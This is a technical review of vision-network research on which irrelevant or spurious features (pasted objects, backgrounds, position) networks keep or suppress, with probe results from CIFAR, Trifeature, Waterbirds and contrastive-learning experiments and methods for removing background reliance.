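A picture can contain an object that has no bearing on its label, such as a sock in the corner of a photograph of a frog. To find out what a network does with such an object, Speicher and colleagues shrank ten of the Transforms-2D cut-outs and pasted one onto each CIFAR-10 photograph. They chose the object and its position at random, so the object did not help predict the photograph's class. Each composite had two possible labels, the class of the photograph and the name of the pasted object.

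They trained four networks, froze them and fitted linear probes for both labels. The table shows the results on photographs with pasted objects, averaged over ten runs. Random guessing would be 10% accurate for either label. The sensitivity scores measure how far the representation moves when only the photograph or only the object changes.

| Training pictures and label | Probe accuracy, class | Probe accuracy, object | Score, photograph | Score, object |
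|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs, class | 89% | 56% | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Photographs with objects, class | 97% | 15% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Photographs with objects, object | 13% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Objects on black, object | 28% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.11 |

A probe could identify the pasted object 56% of the time from a network trained without pasted objects, but only 15% of the time from one trained on photographs with random objects pasted onto them. Accuracy on plain photographs was 98% with both networks. Pasting objects onto the test photographs lowered accuracy by 9 points with the first network and by only 1 point with the second.

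The third network was trained on the same pictures as the second, but to predict the object instead of the photograph's class. The object could be identified from the network's representation every time, but the photograph's class only 13% of the time. Since the pictures were the same, the label must have determined which information the representation kept.

In the first network, the probe was right about the object more than five times as often as guessing, even though the object's score of 0.21 suggests that the network largely ignored it. The two results can differ because the score measures only how far the representation moves, while a probe needs the movement to have a consistent direction. In the last network, changing the photograph moved the representation as far as changing the whole picture, but a probe could read the class only 28% of the time, so most of that movement evidently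 had little to do with class.

This last network had learned to classify the same ten objects on a black background. When the objects were pasted onto photographs, even a newly fitted probe identified them correctly only 25% of the time, because the network's training had not taught it to ignore a photographic background.

Speicher and colleagues point out that someone could use this effect to release models that fail on particular later tasks, and that developers could use it to make models harder to adapt to harmful tasks.

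### The object is lost among other things

Despite the 15% result, the second network evidently produced different numbers for different objects. When the researchers showed it the objects on a black background, a probe named them with 100% accuracy. All four networks did about as well on this test, which Speicher and colleagues attribute to the test being easy, with only ten objects to separate. When the objects had a photograph behind them, the differences in the network's numbers were probably too small or too irregular for a linear probe to find among the much larger differences that the photograph caused.

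The network trained to name pasted objects behaved similarly. A probe on this network identified the class of a plain photograph with 26% accuracy, but only 13% when an object was present. So what these networks ignore depends on what else is in the picture.

### How often the object has to appear

In the experiment above, either all the training pictures had a pasted object or none did. Speicher and colleagues also trained networks to name the photograph's class when 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the pictures contained random objects. This share is the presence rate, which they call "availability". They then probed every network on pictures that all contained objects.

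The accuracy for the photograph's class stayed about the same at every presence rate. The accuracy for the object dropped quickly as soon as some of the training pictures contained one. (When they instead made particular objects go with particular classes, the object became easier to read as the link grew stronger.)

Speicher and colleagues conclude that including irrelevant objects in "a few inputs" is enough to make a network significantly more invariant to those objects. But the lowest nonzero rate they tested was 20% of pictures, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an object is rare.

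In these tests the object was always in the upper right corner, so a network could have learned to give that corner less weight, whatever it contained, instead of learning to ignore the ten objects. Moving the objects to another corner at test time would distinguish between the two explanations. The main experiment does not have this problem because its objects appeared at random positions.

### Comparing with an untrained network

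The 56% in the table is hard to interpret because the table has no probe result for a network with random weights. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether training on plain photographs made the objects easier or harder to decode.

Hermann and Lampinen included this baseline in their Trifeature experiments, where they trained each network to recognise shape, texture or colour. They tested the networks on values of the irrelevant features that had not appeared in training, so a network trained on colour had to recognise red on unfamiliar shapes.

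The experiments also used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of many small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. With 23 letters to choose from, guessing is right 4.3% of the time, but a probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60% of the time. In an untrained ResNet-50, a probe just before the final pooling did so about 25% of the time.

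On the Navon figures, as on Trifeature, training made the irrelevant feature harder for probes to read than it was in the untrained network, though they still did better than chance. The relevant feature became easier to read, unless a probe could already read it perfectly. Both AlexNet and ResNet-50 showed this pattern.

Random weights do so well because they mix the pixel values in many ways, and some weighted sum of the mixtures will usually track the feature. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a wide enough set of random features lets a linear probe read almost any property that varies smoothly with the input. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what training did. The paper notes that low accuracy can mislead too, since a linear probe can fail on features that a network stores linearly but packs into overlapping directions.

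Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole representations by checking whether two networks treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. Networks trained on one Trifeature task resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different task. Training on different tasks had evidently changed the representations in different ways, while leaving much of the untrained representation intact.

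### Suppressed or erased

A feature is erased if no method, however flexible, could recover it from the representation, and suppressed if it is still there but weaker or harder to read. A linear probe can perform at chance in either case. In the experiments above, the probes mostly stayed above chance, even if only slightly. The 15% for the pasted object had a standard deviation of 1 point over ten runs, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

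*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied the difference in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into 4 numbers and then rebuilds them, so the features have to share directions. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, lay at opposite ends of the same direction. After normal training, the researchers added a penalty for outputting B, and the network continued to output the other features. They measured detection as the probability that an input containing B gets a higher output for B than an input without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

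When only the output stage could change, detection fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The researchers then restored a single number, the bias added to B's output, and detection rose to 0.82. The four numbers were frozen, so they had contained information about B throughout. Detection had fallen because B's output stayed below its threshold.

When the first stage could also change, B's contribution to the four numbers shrank to about a ninetieth of its former size. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and the score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.87 to 0.51. More flexible probes could still detect B, so it was suppressed but not completely erased.

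Samanta and colleagues also found that B could weaken when they trained only the other 15 outputs and put no penalty on B. Because the features share space in the network, B interferes with the others, and shrinking it reduces their errors. Something similar probably happens to pasted objects. They lowered accuracy on the photographs by 9 points in a network that had not been trained with pasted objects, so training on the photograph's class alone should weaken their effect.

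More flexible probes do not always recover much more information. In a separate task, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on strings of binary digits, where one feature depended on whether two digits differed. When a network had stopped using this feature, a probe with an extra layer of 64 units recovered it only slightly better than a linear probe did. A linear probe could still identify a single digit about 80% of the time, so the network had kept much of the information about individual digits but hardly any about whether they differed. A more powerful probe, or more data, might have recovered the feature better.

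### Ignoring things that matter

A network can also ignore features that are relevant to the label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They demonstrated it with a network whose input can be recovered from its final layer, so no information is lost. That layer has as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the scores for the 1,000 categories, and the classifier disregards the rest.

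The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the disregarded numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. They got nearly the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting the pixels step by step.

We would expect different pictures to share the same scores, because a picture contains far more than 1,000 numbers. But it is surprising that these pictures can look fairly natural and show completely different things. However, the experiment concerns the output scores, which the network computes after the representation that developers reuse. It also uses specially constructed pictures, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary photographs cause the same failure.

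The disregarded numbers contained useful information, since a classifier trained on them did even better than the original one. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the disregard to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards the network for giving the right label a high probability. Once some features are enough to do that, the network gets no further reward for using the others.

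Researchers added one pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, at a position that gave away the answer. A ResNet classified every training picture correctly but misclassified 74% of the test pictures when the pixel was removed, although the digits were still plainly visible. An invertible network, which preserves all the information in a picture but classifies it using only some of its output numbers, misclassified 57%. This fell to 35% when the researchers changed the training objective to penalise class information in the numbers the network disregarded. The drop supports the explanation that the usual objective lets networks disregard useful class information, although 35% is still a very high error rate for handwritten digits.

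### Irrelevant to the label but useful to the network

An object's position doesn't determine its category, but a network may need to locate the object before recognising it. Position is therefore irrelevant in a different way from a pasted sock, and networks seem to treat the two differently.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, used computer-generated pictures of single objects to run an experiment much like the presence-rate test. They trained networks to estimate one property, such as distance, and either varied or restricted another property in the training pictures. For example, they trained some networks on many categories of object and others on one. Then they probed every layer for the property the task did not require.

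Networks that had seen many categories represented category better in their middle layers, so irrelevant variation does not always lead to suppression. Similarly, networks that had seen objects in varied positions represented position better in those layers. The only exception was in networks trained to name the category, where varying the position made the last two layers more invariant to it, although the middle layers still represented it better.

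This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Speicher and colleagues, who probed only the layer just before the output of networks trained to name things. Xie and colleagues also found suppression in that layer. The pasted objects may have been easier to read in the earlier layers, but nobody probed those.

Networks can also use such properties. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks with feedback connections to recognise digits and items of clothing among scrambled pieces of other objects. The networks processed each picture in four steps. Probes for the object's location, size and orientation, each with two possible values, were right 65% of the time on average after the first step and 85% after the fourth. As the feedback altered the picture, the scrambled pieces faded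 from it.

To check whether the networks used the object's location, the researchers replaced the feedback at one step with feedback from a copy of the picture in which the object was somewhere else. Accuracy fell more than it did after a random change of the same size. The networks had therefore used location to find the object while filtering out irrelevant clutter. The setting was simple, with only two possible values for each property, and most image classifiers have no feedback connections.

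Networks can also store a property in its own directions, so that it is kept but doesn't interfere with recognition. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured this in a wide range of trained vision models. They used 4,000 pictures that varied the background, the lighting, the object's pose or the camera's viewpoint one at a time. For each property, they calculated how much of the resulting variation in the representation lay outside the directions in which the other properties changed it, a measure they call factorization.

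In the last layers, trained models had higher factorization than an untrained network for all four properties. Training usually made models more invariant to background and lighting, but less invariant to pose and viewpoint.

The researchers used recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys to show why the arrangement matters. They rotated the data mathematically so that differences between objects overlapped more with differences in pose, position and background. This didn't change the amount of each kind of variation or the measured invariance, but a decoder became much worse at identifying the objects. Good recognition can therefore depend on keeping irrelevant variation separate from differences between objects, as well as on reducing it.

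### When training has no labels

In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar representations, and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. The training uses no labels, so a pasted object is "irrelevant" only to the person who later uses the network. If the object appears in both copies, it helps the network match them.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, put nine copies of a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph so that cropping would rarely remove them all. They varied how many different digit images they used across the dataset. The more they used, the fewer photographs shared each one, until the digit alone was almost enough to identify the photograph.

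As the number of digit images rose, probes on a contrastive network called SimCLR identified the digit more accurately and the photograph's category much less accurately. In a network trained on the ImageNet labels, the number of digit images hardly affected accuracy. The extra object therefore interfered with recognition of the main one only when the extra object was useful for the training task.

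Another experiment used images of two digits placed at random positions on a blank canvas. One digit was always 20 by 20 pixels, and the other ranged from that size to 80 by 80. The table shows how accurately probes identified the fixed-size digit. Temperature is a setting in the contrastive objective.

| Training | Other digit 20 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
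| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, a large neighbour reduced accuracy on the small digit almost to the level of an untrained network. The network had hardly learned to read the small digit, whereas Hermann and Lampinen's networks had lost information that was readable before training. The effect was weaker at the lower temperature but still present. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures are not fully realistic, and they mostly tested methods that compare each picture with others, as SimCLR does.

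The contrastive objective alone does not determine which features a network keeps. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves, for an idealised model of the data, that for any feature there is one network that suppresses it and another that distinguishes its values, and that both reach the lowest possible loss. Which features survive must therefore depend on other things, such as the network's design, how the training pictures are altered, and which solution training reaches first.

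*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports the same kind of suppression on Trifeature, where probes on contrastive networks recover colour and texture well but shape poorly. This may be because two crops of a picture usually share a texture but often don't share a whole outline.

The researchers also tested CLIP, a large pretrained model that links pictures with text. CLIP gave very similar representations to pictures of objects facing quite different directions, and it did poorly on a range of other attributes. One plausible reason is that captions seldom mention which way an object faces, so training on them does little to make CLIP encode it. But the cause is hard to establish because the researchers could not vary CLIP's training pictures or captions as they could with composites.

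## Which cue a network keeps when two predict the label

Speicher and colleagues pasted random objects onto photographs, so the object did not predict the photograph's class. A designer can change this with a single setting, α, the fraction of pictures in which the program picks the object according to the class, for example a sock for every frog and a banana for every truck. In the rest, it picks the object at random. Raising α above 0 turns the object from an irrelevant detail into a spurious cue. The designer can then test the network on pictures that break the link, such as a frog with a banana.

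### Strengthening the link step by step

Speicher and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs at nine values of α between 0 and 1. Each of the ten classes had its own object, always in the upper right corner. Because a random draw also picks the matching object one time in ten, object and class agree in a share α + (1 − α)/10 of the pictures, or 82% at α = 0.8. As before, they then probed each network for the class and the object, using pictures with random objects.

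The object became steadily easier to decode as α rose, and its probe reached 100% accuracy at α = 1. Accuracy for the photograph's class stayed roughly constant up to α = 0.95 and dropped only at α = 1.

At α = 0.95, a network that used only the corner would classify 95.5% of its training pictures correctly. The remaining pictures, about 2,250 out of 50,000, where the corner predicts the wrong label, were apparently enough to keep the class of the photograph in the representation. At α = 1 there are no such pictures, so the two cues are confounded.

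Since decodability does not measure reliance, the object may still have decided most of the network's answers at α = 0.95.

### Trifeature gives a different curve

Hermann and Lampinen ran a similar test on Trifeature. They linked two of its three features (shape, texture and colour) by setting the probability that one matches the other. At 0.5, for instance, half of the triangles are red and the rest are other colours. One of the linked features always defined the label, and the third stayed random.

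Here, probes mostly decoded the secondary feature no better than in an untrained network, and often worse. The drop was about the same at every strength of the link until the match was very close. At a probability of 0.9, the secondary feature in AlexNet was slightly easier to decode than before training.

The two curves may differ because the core cue was harder to learn in one experiment than in the other. Its reliability can't explain the difference, since it predicted the label perfectly in both. Telling frogs from deer in 32-by-32-pixel photographs is much harder than telling rendered triangles from squares. While a network still does badly on the photographs, responding to a sock in the corner lowers its training error, so training strengthens that response. A network that quickly learns to classify the rendered shapes has less error left for a second cue to reduce.

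The spurious cues also differ, since each CIFAR class had one cut-out in one fixed place, whereas the Trifeature shapes moved and turned. Speicher and colleagues had no untrained baseline, so their rising curve could lie partly or wholly below the level that Hermann and Lampinen would count as suppression. That would remove some of the disagreement but wouldn't explain why one curve rises and the other stays flat. Repeating the CIFAR sweep with an untrained baseline and an easier set of photographs would help separate these explanations.

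The two experiments agree better when the link between cue and label is perfect. When two cues were equally reliable, Hermann and Lampinen's networks always represented one much more clearly than the other, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the less favoured feature was harder to read after training than before, even though it predicted every label. The ranking matched how easily probes could read the features from an untrained network, so probing a network before training might predict which cue it will favour.

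A network can rely more on an easy cue than on a hard one even when the easy cue is less reliable. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on strings of binary digits. One half of each string contained a cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a harder cue, whether two digits differ. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy cue when that cue agreed 80% of the time. The researchers measured this reliance by making each cue uninformative in turn. They trained on only 256 strings, and a larger training set might have made the hard cue easier to learn.

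### Separating reliability from ease

Two properties of a cue affect whether a network keeps it. Predictivity is how often the cue agrees with the label, and ease of extraction is how readily a network can pick the cue out of its input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the second property "availability" and built a generator that sets the two properties separately. Speicher and colleagues use "availability" in a different sense.

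The generator first draws a label y, either +1 or −1. It then draws z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core cue from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of each number predicts the label, and a larger μ makes the prediction right more often. For a cue that is right 90% of the time, μ is 1.28, and for one that is right 85% of the time, it is 1.04.

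The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. The generator turns them into a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The α's, which have nothing to do with the α of the CIFAR sweep, set the ease of extraction. If α_s is 64 times α_c, the shortcut takes up a far larger range of the input but is no better at predicting the label. In another version, the generator hides a cue behind layers of a random network, so that the trained network has to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it.

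Using the shortcut is not always a fault, because even a weaker cue can add information. The measure of bias therefore compares the trained network with the statistically best classifier. Let ŷ be 1 or 0 according to the classifier's decision on each of n test points, spread evenly over the possible values of z_s and z_c. Then

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| ),

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

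Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue. In the main experiments, the two cues had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core cue 90%, the best classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. A network counts as biased only if its reliance is higher than that classifier's.

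When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract. When one cue was sufficiently easier to extract, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. This bias toward the easier cue grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues then replaced the two numbers with images of a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the core cue. The size of each shape determined how easily the network could extract its colour. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. With a size ratio of 4, the bias remained even when the circle's colour was less predictive. A background usually covers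 more of a photograph than the object does, so its size alone could give the background an advantage.

But size alone can't explain which cue the network keeps, because the objects in the CIFAR sweep were small and still displaced the photograph's class at α = 1. An identical cut-out in a fixed corner is presumably easy to extract because it hardly varies.

### A theory of the bias

Hermann and colleagues also studied the bias mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Like Perin and Deny in their theory of rotation, they assume a very wide network, in which the kernel hardly changes during training.

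They considered networks with one hidden layer and asked how much the learned function changes when one cue becomes slightly stronger in the input. A linear network is equally sensitive to both cues, however large either is. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ. Greater ease can therefore make up for lower predictivity. The ReLU network is more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time if the first cue's α is more than 1.24 times the second's.

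This derivation gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the difference is negligible for small changes. The derivation also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together. A cue that is wrong 10% of the time requires overlapping classes, so the theory doesn't strictly cover the cases in the experiments.

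In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) object to the same assumption, since examples in real datasets are widely scattered. They analyse the kernel through its eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs that the kernel only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue λ. During training, the error along each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is time and η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. In a linear network trained on clustered data, the patterns for the biggest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. If most waterbirds in a dataset appear on water, "bird on water" is one of these big clusters.

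The big clusters also keep more influence once training has finished. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin. The final weight on a cluster containing a share π of the data is then

π / (V + π),

where V is the average scatter within clusters. Take one cluster with 90% of the data and another with 10%. If V = 1, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If V = 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.990, and the imbalance almost disappears. By assuming tight clusters, the earlier theory had left out this effect.

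The linear network in Lim and colleagues' analysis has a preference, while Hermann and colleagues found linear networks nearly unbiased, because the two papers measure different things. Lim and colleagues derive the weights of the best linear fit to a lopsided dataset, measured by squared error. Hermann and colleagues subtract the best classifier's reliance on a cue before measuring bias. A network can thus rely on a shortcut because doing so fits the data, and rely on it more because its nonlinear units bias it towards cues that are easy to extract.

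Lim and colleagues show that the preference for large clusters can persist even when training penalizes large margins, where the margin is the gap between the right label's score and the next-highest score. Training's tendency to keep widening the margin, a popular explanation of shortcuts, is therefore not the only cause. Their theorems cover linear networks, but in experiments with a ResNet-18 the shortcut labels were again less predictive than the core labels and more closely aligned with the top eigenfunctions.

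### Waterbirds

The standard composite dataset for this problem is Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built it in 2019 by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set the background matches the bird 95% of the time:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
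| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Average accuracy would hide a failure on the 56 waterbirds on land, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of Waterbirds that differed in how strongly the background was linked to the bird label. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version and tested the networks on ordinary composites and on birds against plain grey.

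| Training pictures | Worst group, composites | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three networks were trained on the same kinds of bird and scene, so the fall from 91.9% to 38.4% comes from the link between bird and background. With the background removed, all three recognised the birds almost equally well, including the one trained without any mismatched birds.

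The network in the bottom row had no backgrounds to learn from, yet it did about as badly on composites as the one trained with a 95% match. An unfamiliar background can apparently confuse a network as much as a misleading one. Low worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut, unless there is a comparison such as the one with the 50% version.

Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds to test their account of how a cue's ease of extraction affects whether a network relies on it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on images where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would for the statistically best classifier. They then made the background harder to extract by enlarging the bird, removing patches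 of scenery or removing the background's colour. Each change raised accuracy on the mismatched images. Lim and colleagues found a related pattern in small convolutional networks, where the features with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background.

### Retraining only the last layer

If the network still represents the bird, its errors may come from an output layer that gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting. They froze the representation and replaced the output layer with a new one, trained on a small set of held-out pictures in which all four combinations of bird type and background are equally common. The new layer is essentially a linear probe for the core cue, fitted on data in which the background does not predict the label.

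Retraining only the output layer works well on Waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports a later comparison in which this method raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%. Since the weights below the output layer did not change, the layers below it must already have represented the information about the bird in a form that a linear layer could use.

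However, the ResNet-50 had learned about birds from ImageNet before it was trained on Waterbirds. To rule out the effect of this pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on Dominoes, a set of images made of two halves. The spurious cue is a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The core cue, in the bottom half, is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

When the halves always matched in training, every network relied entirely on the top digit and got 0% of the worst group right. A new linear readout, fitted on balanced data, still recovered the 7s and 9s and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. If even 1% of the training pictures were mismatched, the readout recovered all three core cues almost as well as a network trained on pictures without the top half.

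This fits the CIFAR sweep, where a few exceptions also kept the harder cue readable. It also conflicts less than it seems to with the suppressed features that Hermann and Lampinen found. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that one can construct cases where a network suppresses a predictive feature, but they claim that many realistic cases are milder. Their own cars and trucks come close to being such a constructed case.

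So a network may ignore the bird in its answers while representing it in detail. After the repair, the new output layer gives the background less weight, but the frozen representation still contains as much information about the background as before. Fitting another output layer on data with the old link between background and label can therefore bring the old mistakes back.

### Following the background through the network

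Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced where in the network the background takes effect. They paired each picture with a copy that showed the same bird with the background removed or replaced, and ran both through the network. At a chosen layer, they replaced the original's activations at the background positions with the copy's, then let the remaining layers finish the computation.

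Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with a water background and 3 without it. If overwriting the numbers lowers the score from 8 to 4, it removes 4 of the 5 points the background added, or 80%. Wang and Lu call this fraction withdrawability. They also measured locality, the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the background's positions.

In a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, tested on Waterbirds and a similar dataset of cars called UrbanCars, locality fell before withdrawability in 80% to 89% of the image pairs. Once withdrawability fell, it typically stayed low. Wang and Lu call this point lock-in, and its median was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. After lock-in, overwriting the background's positions had little effect on the answer.

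This happens partly because convolutions and attention both mix information between positions, so in the later layers the numbers at the bird's position also depend on the water around it. Repairs worked better before lock-in, giving a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best repair after it.

Because a new output layer comes after this mixing, Wang and Lu checked how close a repaired network's answers came to those it would give without the cue. On their scale, 0 means the cue has no remaining effect. Last-layer retraining scored 0.61 on Waterbirds, even though its worst-group accuracy was 89.8%. Their method, Evidence Reset, rebuilds the numbers that represent the background at a layer chosen for each picture. It scored 0.14, with a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%.

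The comparison favors Evidence Reset because it receives a mask of the background for every test picture and is trained directly to match the cue-free answer. The scale is also hard to interpret, since an unrepaired network should score 1 by definition, but the reported figure for ordinary training is 0.89. Still, the score of 0.61 supports the view that a network can pass the worst-group test while the background still affects its predicted probabilities.

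### When no training picture breaks the link

Retraining the last layer requires some pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all of these, the method's worst-group accuracy fell to 15.1%, below the 33.4% of ordinary training. If every waterbird is on water, reweighting the pictures can't favour the bird over the water as a cue.

However, someone who can separate birds from backgrounds can make the missing examples. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, starts with 287 training pictures in which people have marked the patches that contain the bird. A small network learns from these to find the bird in all the other pictures. A second network fills the holes left by the cut-out birds, and the program pastes each bird onto a background from another picture. The classifier then trains on these composites, much as Xiao and colleagues had trained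 classifiers on images with random backgrounds for nine ImageNet classes.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes a change to the representation instead. The researchers worked with CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, and began by asking whether the representation of a composite is roughly the sum of two parts:

representation of the composite ≈ object part + background part.

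Across 300,000 composites, the cosine similarity between the representation of the whole image and the sum of the representations of its parts averaged 0.82 for CLIP, 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.66 for DINOv2. These figures may overstate how separate the parts are, because the representations of all natural images point in broadly similar directions in such models, which raises the similarity between any image and any such sum.

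If a representation is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, averaging over many backgrounds should remove the background's influence. The researchers pasted each bird onto many random scenes and averaged the resulting representations. The object part is the same in every scene, while the background parts average toward a constant shared by all birds, with leftover variance that shrinks inversely with the number of scenes. They then trained the model to produce a bird's averaged representation for every composite of that bird, froze the model, and fitted an ordinary linear readout on Waterbirds.

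The table gives worst-group accuracy from the two papers. Ordinary composites with random backgrounds serve as a control for CLIP, because that network was trained on the same extra pictures but learned to classify them by label.

| Network and training | Background matches 95% | Always matches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained | 90.7% | 15.1% |
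| ResNet-50, AutoBackSwap with any background | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| CLIP, readout only | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP, control, then readout | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP, averaged targets, then readout | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The readout in the last row was trained on pictures where bird and background always agreed, but it still used the bird because the representation no longer contained usable information about the background. Here the network ignores the background in the representation itself, and a later output layer can't easily undo that.

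Both methods succeed because they use information about which pixels belong to the bird. Waterbirds with a perfect match does not contain this information, so neither method shows that a network can identify the core cue by itself. General-purpose image alterations are no substitute. When Roder and Schweighofer trained with strong colour changes and mixtures of different pictures, worst-group accuracy with no mismatched birds in the training data fell from 33.4% to 15.9%.

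AutoBackSwap still worked when the masks included too much background, but it did much worse when they missed parts of the bird. Those parts stay in the background, and the program then pastes other birds over them, which probably gives the classifier conflicting training examples. The quality of the filling mattered less. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points.

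Removing the background from CLIP's representation also required some care not to remove other useful information. In one test, two arbitrary targets, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds, replaced the averaged ones. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on composites but only 11.7% on real photographs. The averaged targets preserved enough of the original representation to avoid this drop. Training with them on composites that included no trucks even raised worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks in real photographs by 30 points. However, the retrained model is worse at recognising backgrounds, so it is a poor starting point for later tasks that depend on the scene.

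## Testing finished models with moved objects and swapped backgrounds

The networks in the Transforms-2D and Waterbirds experiments were trained on composites. Someone choosing a finished classifier wants to know how accurate it remains when an object moves or its surroundings change. Researchers test this by running the classifier, with its weights unchanged, on composites and counting the correct answers. The results show how much the classifier relies on an object's position and surroundings, but little about what its representation contains.

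### Mapping accuracy over the picture

SI-Score's location set shows each object at 441 positions. For every position, researchers average a classifier's accuracy over all the composites with an object centred there, which gives a map of where the classifier does well. To compare classifiers, Yung and colleagues divide each value on the map by the highest one:

relative accuracy at a position = accuracy there / accuracy at the best position.

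Suppose one classifier is right 80% of the time at its best position and 60% near the edge, while another is right 60% and 48% of the time. The first is more accurate in both places, but it keeps only 75% of its best accuracy near the edge, while the second keeps 80%. The raw maps show which classifier recognises objects better, and the relative maps show which loses a smaller share of its accuracy when the objects move.

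Djolonga and colleagues, who built the dataset, instead divide by the map's 95th percentile, which only about 22 of the 441 positions exceed. This makes the result depend less on any single position that is high by chance.

But relative accuracy can mislead. A classifier that guessed at random would have a flat map. A more accurate classifier also tends to have a flatter map simply because of the arithmetic. If the first classifier above made half as many errors everywhere, it would be right 90% of the time at its best position and 80% near the edge. It would keep 89% of its best accuracy instead of 75%, although errors would still be twice as common near the edge. A classifier's answers could also change with position even if its map were flat, because it could recognise some objects only on the left and an equal number only on the right.

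### More pretraining, flatter maps

Djolonga and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and the much larger ResNet-101x3, on parts of ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million photographs. They then fine-tuned the networks on ordinary ImageNet and tested them on SI-Score.

The more photographs a network had trained on, the less its accuracy depended on the object's position, with accuracy improving more in the outer parts of the picture than in the middle. Accuracy also varied less with rotation angle and object size, and among sizes it improved most for small objects that covered 10% to 20% of the picture. The larger network was less sensitive to position, angle and size than the smaller one.

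More pretraining also made the networks more accurate overall, so the arithmetic described above probably explains some of the flattening. The result is still consistent with the CIFAR experiments of Speicher and colleagues, in which adding photographs gave some of the same benefit as training on the right transformations.

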